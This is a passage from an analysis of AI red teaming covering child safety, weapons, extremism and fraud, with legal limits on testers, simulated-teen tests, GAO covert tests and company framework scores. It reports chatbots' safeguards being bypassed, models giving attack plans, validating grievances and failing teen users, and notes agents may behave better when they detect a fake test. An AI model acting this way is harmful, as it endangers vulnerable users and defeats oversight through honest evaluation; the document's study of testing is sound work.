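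Compulsory disclosure can help criminals by making attacks public, though a developer can reduce this risk by fixing a flaw before the details come out. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* also warns that companies might respond to compulsory disclosure with easier tests or fewer of them. Some organisations have taken vulnerable machines offline before a security test to avoid an embarrassing result, and an AI developer could do much the same by giving its testers a narrow brief.

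Rules could reduce that temptation by requiring developers to report how they searched as well as what they found. Marlow's makers could publish the brief, the number of conversations on each subject, how they chose them and how many types of failure appeared only once, without revealing any working attacks. A reader could then see that all 3,000 clean conversations were about fraud and none were about loneliness.

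## How well child safety is covered

Child safety is the hardest area for open-ended red teaming because the law forbids some of the testing. In most harm areas, a tester who notices something odd can keep probing to see where it leads. A tester who does that with an image generator and a request involving a child may commit a serious crime if the test succeeds. A developer could therefore publish every detail of how its testers searched and still have a large gap in its coverage.

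The term also covers at least four harms that call for different tests.

| Harm | Who is using the model | What gets in a tester's way |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse material | Someone who wants to make it | Making or keeping the result is a crime in many countries |
| Help with grooming | An adult who wants access to a child | Keeping a detailed answer may be a crime |
| Sexualised conversation with a minor | A child or teenager | An adult has to play the child |
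| Self-harm or dependence | A child or teenager | An adult has to play the child, perhaps for weeks |

A single score for all four would be misleading, because a model that can't generate images can't produce an image of child abuse but may still respond badly to a suicidal fourteen-year-old.

### When a successful test is a crime

UK law forbids making or possessing child sexual abuse material, even if the child is computer-generated. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers and child protection groups therefore couldn't test directly whether a model would produce it. Most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British charity that tracks abuse images online, pointed out that a tester could commit an offence by inadvertently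 creating such material.

Written answers can also create legal risks for testers. In England and Wales, it is an offence to possess advice on sexually abusing children, so a tester who got a chatbot to explain grooming tactics might break the law by saving the transcript. Having a legitimate reason is a defence, but the tester would have to prove it. Red teams that don't keep transcripts because of this risk can't show anyone else what they found.

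In Germany, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk. Goger works for Bavaria's cybercrime prosecution office. A company worried about this legal risk might hesitate to give outside testers a version of its model without safeguards.

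US law is less clear-cut. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the Constitution limits prosecutions over computer-generated abuse images. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't ban all such images when no real child was involved, but obscene images and those showing an identifiable child can still be illegal. These limits give testers little protection, because they can't tell beforehand which kind of image a model will make, especially if its developer trained it on pictures of real abuse.

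Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, returned to the problem in the *New York Times* in January 2026. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. She wants Congress to create a safe harbour that would protect responsible testers from prosecution. According to Newser, she compares this with computer security, where the Justice Department protected "good-faith" researchers in 2022, but only after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

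A safe harbour could let offenders claim that they were testing. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring testers to register in advance, or to report and destroy whatever they produced. These details are still open, and Pfefferkorn is asking for hearings on what the safe harbour should cover.

### Britain's testing defence

The UK government chose to approve testers one by one. Its announcement of 12 November 2025, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, said ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. The bill before Parliament already allowed some testing for abuse material. On the same day, Hanson (2025) widened the plan in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and advice on grooming.

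The result is section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. It lets the Secretary of State create a defence for testers through regulations, but sets no deadline for doing so. Testers are protected only once the regulations exist and the minister has authorised those testers. Until then, someone who makes an abuse image to test a model is in the same legal position as before the announcement.

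The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, let ministers withdraw it, set fines for breaches and charge fees to recover costs. AISI is helping the Home Office design the conditions. It expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations and to set clear parameters for their tests, with measures to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

These precautions are sensible for dangerous material, but they make the testing scoped rather than open-ended. Under the scheme, a few approved people will follow a plan, while advocates of free exploration want many kinds of people to follow their own ideas. The testers may still find new routes to the harm if the parameters allow it.

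Testing will also be optional, so a company that doesn't want to know what its model can do can choose not to apply. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that campaigners want mandatory safeguards, and the children's charity NSPCC has argued for a duty to test.

### Testing without making the material

A developer that can't test an image generator directly can still disconnect the generator and test only the filter in front of it. Suppose Marlow's makers add an image generator and test its filter this way with 2,000 prohibited requests. The filter stops 1,980. The other 20 would have reached the generator, but nobody can lawfully find out how many would have produced abuse images, so the failure rate on these requests is between 0% and 1%.

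This test also misses failures that start with an innocent request. If a parent asks for a birthday invitation with children on it and the tool returns something sexualised, the filter correctly allowed the request, and the fault is in the part the company disconnected.

The company could instead check whether the tool makes sexual pictures of adults, which is legal in many places. A refusal would be mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't show how the tool handles requests about children, or what someone could do with an open-weight model after retraining it.

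Developers can also search their training data for abuse images and remove them. This is worth doing because many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included images of real abuse, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. But a search for known images misses new ones, and AISI lists reliable detection in both training data and outputs as an unsolved problem.

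If red teaming doesn't find a failure before release, developers may learn of it only afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* describes how users publicly exposed such a failure in December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated and shared a sexualised image of two young girls. A later post from Grok's account put their ages at 12 to 16.

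The number of AI-generated abuse images and videos found online gives some idea of the scale of the problem, but it doesn't measure any one company's safeguards. The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Some offenders adapt models themselves, which even a perfect test of a company's finished chatbot would miss. The factsheet describes one webpage with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

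### What Anthropic's scores cover

According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, the model outputs only text, so its child safety tests concern conversation. Anthropic reports that the model generally did as well as its predecessor or better across harmful requests, mental health, child safety and bias.

In the multi-turn child safety tests, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored much higher in the consumer app than through the API. The API score could be the better guide for parents whose child uses a homework helper that another company built on the API.

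Fable 5.1 scored 100% in the app, but the test may have been too small to rule out occasional failures. Its API score of 84% had a margin of error of 6 points, which suggests a test of about 140 conversations. If the app test was the same size, the true failure rate could still be about 2% (3/140), or higher if the conversations came from only a few scenarios.

Anthropic classifies suicide and self-harm under mental health, so even a perfect child safety score is no evidence of how a model treats a depressed teenager. The self-harm score is not enough to judge this, because a reply that suits an adult may not suit a child.

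Comparing companies is harder still. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry paper, warns that a company may find more harmful outputs only because it tested more widely or more rigorously. This argument is correct, though it also serves technology companies' interests. For example, a developer that published only single-message results could easily look safer than Anthropic.

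### Adults posing as teenagers

Outsiders can test how a chatbot treats young users by opening accounts as if they were teenagers. The most informative published test is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched a teen mode on 18 August. It then repeated the tests with the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts, using more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch.

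After teen mode launched, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought necessary. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. Some protections had got worse, but OpenAI may have made other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks, so the comparison can't prove that teen mode was the cause. It does show that the launch didn't fix the problems.

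OpenAI had promised to notify parents in "limited high-risk situations". The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

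The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts isn't a failure rate, because not every prompt should trigger an alert. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, because a teenager in crisis may have opened an account only hours earlier.

The institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it reviews, and says it has full editorial independence. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, so the money doesn't seem to have made this rating more lenient.

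#### "Safety Not Found"

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test called "Safety Not Found". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and the share rose to 82% with simple bypass techniques. ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and parents received no notification in almost all the cases where the group thought they should have. The article misnames the group as the Center for Countering Digital Harm.

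Newsroom America doesn't give the number of responses, but even with only 100 in each condition, chance is very unlikely to produce a jump from 41% to 82%. The missing information about the prompts and the definition of "harmful" matters more. A rate of 41% would be alarming if the prompts were mostly blunt requests for dangerous help, but if they included many borderline questions, it would depend largely on how strict the graders were.

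The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test, *Fake friend*, is easier to assess. Researchers posed as three 13-year-olds with problems involving mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, and held conversations with ChatGPT for up to two hours, guided by a fixed list of 20 prompts. They also repeated their questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The Associated Press reviewed over three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then provided a detailed, personalized plan. Meta's testers had noticed the same pattern in early versions of Llama 2.

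The change from over half to 41% would be evidence of progress only if the group had used the same prompts and marking rules both times.

In response to the 2025 test, OpenAI said it was still refining ChatGPT. Newsroom America's article on the new test includes no reply from the company. The Center says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the Center has a stake in the argument. The lawsuit also gives OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to look for mistakes in that research.

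#### Tests by a rival

Companies can test each other in the same way. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that Meta contractors used fake teenage accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI on high-risk prompts. A company can afford far more of this work than a charity and can compare rivals with its own product. But it has little reason to publish results in which a rival does better, so such tests are unlikely to give the public a fair ranking.

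In March 2026, the Center and CNN publicly compared ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped plan violence.

### What a fake teenager can't show

A simulated account can prove that a promised protection, such as an alert to parents, failed, but it is much weaker evidence of how often real children are harmed. Adults choose the topics and write the messages, and most teenagers don't spend two hours working through a list of 20 dangerous prompts. An adult may also write more clearly than a real 13-year-old, who might hint at self-harm in slang that the model doesn't recognise. The test would then make the model look safer than it is.

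Fake accounts can trigger the wrong safeguards. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals that include the age of the account, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and stated age. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The software may classify testers who work office hours on new accounts as adults, so it might do better with real teenagers. Still, a user's plain statement that she is 13 seems like enough reason for some caution.

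### Which approach suits which harm

None of the main approaches to red teaming works well for child sexual abuse images. Human testers can't legally explore freely, and fixed tests stop before the model produces such an image. Using an AI attacker doesn't solve the legal problem, because a company still makes an illegal image if its automated software produces one.

Threat modelling has an advantage in child safety because it doesn't require anyone to produce abuse images. AISI is mapping how offenders create, exchange and use AI-generated abuse material, to find where someone could intervene. AISI says that checks on base models before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own computers. A developer that knows this can decide not to release certain weights without waiting for a tester to produce an example.

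Scoped multi-turn tests have the best published record on grooming. Anthropic's tests with simulated users exposed specific weaknesses, such as the model giving detailed findings before the user's purpose was clear, while its single-message test found no problems. The experts who write these scenarios need to know how offenders behave, a subject poorly suited to casual exploration by crowdworkers.

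Repeatable tests have also been the most useful for testing protections for young users in crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute could tell that some protections got worse after the launch only because it had run the same prompts beforehand.

The case for free exploration is still strongest in testing for emotional dependence. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 say that ChatGPT shouldn't claim to have feelings or encourage emotional dependence. A grader can easily check for claims about feelings, but Marlow could avoid them all and still agree every evening that a fourteen-year-old is better off not eating lunch with her classmates. As with the widower, testers would probably notice only if one of them played the girl for several weeks and was free to report that she had stopped mentioning her friends.

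## How well weapons, violent extremism and fraud are covered

The law rarely stops testers from asking a chatbot about weapons, extremism or fraud and reading the reply, but the reply is hard to judge. Correct instructions for a weapon can look like a student's lab notes, and a good scam email looks like any other email.

### Who can test for weapons

An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. In summer 2025, the chatbot produced instructions for planning a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

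Relman could recognise the reply as dangerous because of his training. Someone without it might be alarmed by a procedure that could never work, or overlook a correct one because it was dull. Few people have this knowledge, and a company needs different experts for each kind of weapon, since training in microbiology does not help someone assess a bomb.

Some of the knowledge is also secret. The US government reads the Atomic Energy Act as restricting information about nuclear weapon design even when a private citizen works it out independently. A retired weapons designer can't just grade a chatbot's answers for a company, because confirming that an answer is right would reveal secret information. For the most sensitive questions, developers need help from officials with security clearance, and the public may learn little beyond the overall result.

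Experts can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a beginner's hands, because they know what to ask, notice mistakes and can fill in missing steps. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* includes the AI companies' reply that their tools don't provide enough information to cause real-world harm. That could be true even if everything Relman read was accurate, since a beginner might still get stuck in the laboratory, but a company that relies on this argument ought to test it.

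### From a bad answer to uplift

An alarming answer from a model may contain nothing that isn't already in a library, or it may contain an error that ruins the result. Even a correct answer can't replace years of practice with the equipment. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, distinguishes what a model can do (capability), what it will do when asked (willingness), and how much it helps someone cause harm (uplift). These are often hard to tell apart in a transcript. Capability sets the upper limit on the threat, while uplift can be observed only when the guardrails have failed.

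Real misuse doesn't always succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions a case that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. A count of harmful replies would include those conversations even though the users built no missiles.

Researchers need a comparison group to measure uplift. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use the model or a group that may use only ordinary sources, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, chosen because it takes some of the same skills as the dangerous one. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift on that task.

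Expert red teaming is useful before and after such a trial. Beforehand, experts explore the model to find the steps where it seems to help most, so that months aren't wasted testing a step that anyone can look up. Afterward, they mark the volunteers' work without knowing who had the model, and then read the conversations. These may show that volunteers failed because they asked poor questions, which would be less reassuring than failure caused by bad advice, since people can learn to ask better questions.

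Uplift trials are expensive and often inconclusive. Suppose 12 of 60 volunteers succeed without the model (20%) and 18 of 60 succeed with it (30%). The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 25. A company could truthfully report that it found no significant uplift. To reduce the margin to 5 points, it would need about 570 people in each group.

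A trial with beginners also leaves out trained scientists who lack one particular skill, the people who might worry a biosecurity expert most. If the trial takes months of laboratory work, the developer may have released a stronger model before the results are in.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

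The investigators asked two of the chatbots about a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that they assigned the chatbots to these scenarios at random and labelled the chatbots A to D in the results. ABC News reports that they tested each chatbot only once.

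Each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators bypassed them in every case with techniques that the GAO calls common, and took less than 12 hours per chatbot. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), they would have given up on a chatbot only after 24 working hours without potentially feasible information.

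The investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. A test that stopped there would have given every company a perfect score, so the exercise is strong evidence for letting testers go beyond prewritten prompts. It is weaker evidence that open-ended red teaming discovers new harms, because the GAO had chosen both harms in advance.

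#### What "viable" means

The GAO used one set of people to get answers from the chatbots and another to judge them. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and visited places that the chatbots had suggested. This is a sensible way to use rare expertise, since the experts don't have to spend 12 hours prompting a chatbot themselves.

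*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls. The investigators built nothing, and Brinsa notes that they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints. The GAO used "viable" to mean that someone could probably carry out a plan based on the chatbot's information, not that the attack would succeed.

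The GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but it is concerned that the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. That would be substantial uplift in speed, but measuring it would have required a second team to plan the same attacks without AI.

One test per chatbot is also too few to estimate how often an attempt would work. If all four chatbots were equally hard to break, a true success rate below about 47% would produce four successes in four tests less than 5% of the time, because 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. By the same reasoning, one success on a single chatbot rules out only rates below 5%. The results can't rank the companies either, because nobody outside knows which chatbot was which, and each chatbot faced only one scenario.

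#### How the companies replied

Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify the findings. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release, according to Mascaro. All four told the GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, ABC News adds. The GAO would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the improvements were enough.

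OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and judged that three of them (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. The GAO found that the same chatbot gave viable help with an attack. Both could be right, because three bad responses may be all an attacker needs, and responses that are acceptable individually can still add up to a plan. A developer that published only the share of acceptable responses would report over 99% for this exercise.

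One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

### Help with an attack, or a push towards one

The GAO's investigators played people who had already decided to attack. Violent extremism also involves people who haven't decided anything and who talk to a chatbot about what makes them angry. We can learn very little from the investigators' tests about how chatbots handle those conversations.

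Requests for planning help are the easier of the two to grade, because a grader can judge whether the reply would be useful in an attack. In their March 2026 test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots and collected more than 700 responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, IBTimes UK reports. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

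Yet in the same spring, Claude was one of the four chatbots that gave the GAO what it asked for. The results most likely differ because the GAO put in more effort. The Center's testers posed as 13-year-old boys, while the GAO's investigators were prepared to spend three working days on each chatbot. The first test roughly measures what an impulsive teenager would get, which is more relevant to a parent, and the second what a patient adult would get, which is more relevant to a counterterrorism officer.

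Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, launched its own benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July. Three in five models failed it, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The organisation has also counted more than 30 publicly known cases of people using AI to help with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, which it links to more than 70 deaths. The cases prove that attackers use these tools, but not how many of them would have failed without AI.

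Leading companies' models have also differed sharply in how they handle requests for propaganda, a harm all the companies knew about. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade someone on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest, complied with almost any request without a jailbreak. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the result describes an older model.

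#### When nobody asks for anything

Suppose an unemployed welder tells Marlow every evening that migrants took his job. At first, Marlow responds with sympathy, as it would to anyone out of work. After a few weeks, it agrees that people like him have been betrayed and that nobody will listen until they are forced to. Marlow would still pass every test described so far, because he has never asked it for a plan or a leaflet.

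Researchers have found milder and blunter versions of this. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, examined general-purpose chatbots and AI companions in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the conversations. Arya, a chatbot from Gab.ai, told a user who feared crime by migrants to arm his household. Nomi, a companion chatbot, shifted more slowly and said after ten exchanges that it would no longer defend feminism. A single-message test would have missed Nomi's shift and might have missed Arya's advice, which came several exchanges into the conversation.

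#### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation grew out of an international agreement made after a terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack online. In 2026 the foundation tested 11 chatbots with a new benchmark called Elevate. Mackenzie Rice, who works on the project, said in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that existing safety work on terrorism had focused on planning, propaganda and weapons. She said her team wanted to study an earlier stage, when someone's motivation to cause harm is still developing.

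Windeler and Rice describe the benchmark in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The team uses open-source research into extremism to write scenarios, which are messages that a vulnerable person might send. A panel that includes people who work directly with those leaving violent extremism checks whether the scenarios are realistic. An AI system then plays the user in a conversation with the chatbot, and judges mark the whole conversation against a rubric. The team compares AI judges with human ones but treats the experts' marks as authoritative.

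There are two kinds of scenario. In the exploration scenarios, the user is looking for information, and the chatbot needs to notice a risk and either decline to answer or answer only in part. In the expression scenarios, such as the welder's, the user is airing a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it. Refusing to talk to the welder would be a poor response, since he might then go to someone worse. The foundation held workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on what to mark, and these produced the baseline rule that a model should never push the user further into an ideology.

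People disagree about where venting ends and radicalisation begins, so Elevate uses a majority vote, and a chatbot fails a conversation only if most judges fail it. If five judges read the welder's conversation and two found it dangerous, Marlow would pass. That rule is fair for a ranking, but a developer should also look at the split votes, because the two dissenters may be the judges who have met people like the welder.

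Elevate also can't measure whether a chatbot radicalises anybody. The simulated welder has no beliefs to change, so the judges can only mark what the chatbot writes to him. Testing this on real people would mean exposing vulnerable men to a chatbot that might make them more extreme, and no ethics board should allow that. Researchers could instead study the chatbot conversations of people who later turned violent, if companies or courts released those conversations.

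How much this gap matters depends on what holds attackers back. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has. If so, the most important tests are those like the GAO's. But stabbing someone takes little skill, and lack of motivation is usually what prevents it. Developers need to test whether models increase capability and whether they increase motivation, because the worst attack and the most likely one probably have different causes.

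#### Extremism outside the transcript

The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 exposed a different weakness, in how developers report threats to police. The shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and Windeler and Rice write that OpenAI did not contact local police even though its safety team had recommended it. Even a model that refused perfectly would not have fixed this failure to report. OpenAI now says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. A covert exercise like the GAO's can test whether a developer reports threats, at least if someone warns the police first, but an exercise that uses only the API can't.

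Testers who work on violent extremism have particular legal worries. In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Testing a model for its developer should count as one, but a volunteer who saves alarming transcripts at home would be less sure of having that defence.

### Why fraud hides in ordinary messages

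Testers don't need a security clearance to test for fraud, and bank investigators and many people who have lost money to a scam already know how scams work. But most of what a scammer needs is harmless when anyone else asks for it. In letters to AI companies, which the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee published, Senators Maggie Hassan and Josh Hawley warned that criminals can use AI to identify targets quickly and collect the details for tailor-made scams. A recruiter or a genealogist might ask for the same details.

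The harm from fraud comes mostly from volume. If a scammer writes 20 personal emails a day and 5% of people reply, he gets one reply a day. If he uses a chatbot to send 2,000 slightly worse emails a day and 4% of people reply, he gets 80. A grader who compared the emails side by side would rate the chatbot's as worse and miss the increase in replies.

Refusals don't limit a scammer much. If Marlow refused 95% of requests for a scam email, a scammer would need about 20 tries to get one and could then send it to any number of people. But someone building a weapon would need correct help at many different steps, and each refusal might stop them.

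#### Tests on real people

Fraud is easier to study than weapons or violent extremism because researchers can safely test part of it on volunteers. In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard University, had chatbots write phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information. They sent the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. Even at 5%, a criminal who emailed a million people would get about 50,000 clicks.

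A click rate alone doesn't measure uplift, because people also click on scams that humans wrote. In 2024, Heiding, Simon Lermen and other colleagues compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails in an experiment on 101 people. Standard phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, while emails by human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself each got clicks from 54%. With about 25 people in each group, the tie is only approximate, but it suggests that the AI's main contribution was to lower the cost by doing an expert's work without the expert. A test that marks only the quality of the writing would miss that uplift.

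Even these experiments stop when a person clicks, before anyone loses money. Researchers can't ethically spend months winning someone's trust to see whether they would send their savings, so there is the least evidence about real victims of the most damaging scams.

#### What developers publish about fraud

System cards cover fraud mainly by describing what the model writes, as in Anthropic's unscored romance scam test. None of the three current lists of harms compared earlier has a separate category for fraud.

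Unlike outside testers, a developer can see whether one person is running the same conversation with forty lonely people. Knowing how quickly the company notices such an account would be more useful than knowing how often its model refuses a single request. Testers could measure this by opening accounts, posing as scammers with invented victims and timing the company's response. The GAO's experience with account suspensions suggests that the response might be slow.

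### Other languages and AI agents

All three areas are covered less thoroughly outside English. The CAMLIS testers got information about joining terrorist groups from Llama in languages such as Telugu. Microsoft's results for Phi-3.5 were more reassuring, but they came from languages with far more text for a model to learn from. A company that tests only in languages with that much text may be testing its model only where it is strongest.

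Expertise also becomes scarcer, because a developer that wants to test extremism in Telugu needs someone who speaks it, knows the local movements and can tell a slogan from a song lyric. With fraud, the request and the scam message may be in different languages. A scammer who can't write fluent Gujarati can ask in English for a message in it, and a test conducted entirely in English would not measure that uplift.

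A newer gap in coverage is AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. *AgentHarm*, a 2024 benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, gave models 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, using simulated tools so that nobody was harmed. The leading models of the time were surprisingly compliant, even without a jailbreak. Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark's design is still useful because it tested whether agents could complete the tasks as well as whether they refused.

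A scammer who uses a chatbot to write an email still has to find the victims, send the messages and answer the replies, but an agent might do all of it. Testers therefore have to look for violations in a log of the agent's actions, most of which look like office work. They also have to build a convincing test environment, with fake inboxes and bank accounts, and the model may behave better if it detects that they are fake.

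### The four areas side by side

Developers need to track each area separately, because changes in individual areas can cancel out in an average. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that one update to Gemini left its overall failure rate roughly unchanged but raised the rate for some harms and lowered it for others. The table compares the three areas with child safety.

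| Area | Testers needed | Legal limits | Public evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Scientists and weapons specialists, some with security clearance | Secrecy rules, especially on nuclear design | The GAO got viable attack information from four chatbots, testing each once | Uplift for people who already have some training |
| Violent extremism | Counterterrorism analysts and people who help others leave extremist groups | Some countries restrict collecting terrorist material | Three in five models failed a terrorism test, according to CBS News | Whether long conversations change real people |
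| Fraud | Fraud investigators and speakers of victims' languages | Researchers need consent to deceive people | About 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written emails | Long scams, and scams run by agents |
| Child safety | Child protection specialists | Making abuse images is a crime in many countries | Multi-turn scores from Anthropic and outside tests with simulated teenagers | What image generators produce when a filter fails |

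## Whether findings reach threat models in practice

A tester who finds something new in any of these four areas still has to get it to the people who maintain the company's threat models. Risk-management specialists complain that companies connect red teaming and threat modeling poorly. Companies' own documents mostly support this complaint, but there is less evidence about what companies do in practice, and it is more mixed.

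### What companies promise

In SaferAI's study of twelve companies' safety frameworks, first published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues found no company that commits to using red-team findings in its threat models. They gave no company more than 10% on that criterion or on finding unknown risks. A score of 10% means that a company barely mentions a subject and gives almost no detail.

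In their frameworks, Amazon and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, indicate that red teaming may find new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of these frameworks describes a search designed to find a kind of harm that the company isn't already tracking.

A company could improve on most of its weaknesses by copying a rival, but it would find almost nothing to copy on unknown risks. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, compared with the median of 18%.

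The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, used similar scores for five companies in July 2025.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for unknown risks | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat modelling overall | 41% | 36% | 25% | 69% | 1% |
| Using red-team findings in threat models | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

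Meta scored 90% for having and publishing threat models, but only 10% for having a way to incorporate red teamers' findings into them.

The institute's criteria match SaferAI's almost word for word, so the July scores look like an earlier round of the same assessment rather than a second opinion. Between the two rounds, xAI's score on threat modelling rose from 1% to 31%, probably because the company published its final framework in August 2025. Meta's fell from 69% to 41%, which could reflect a change in its framework or stricter marking.

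### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored companies' written commitments, not their practice. Stelling and colleagues excluded system cards and research papers, partly because these may describe something a company did only once. Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers, for example, didn't count because outsiders couldn't tell whether the company still worked that way.

A company's safety framework can understate or overstate what the company does in practice. Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 products and written openly about its methods, yet Microsoft's framework scored 7% for risk identification, tied for the lowest of the twelve companies. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

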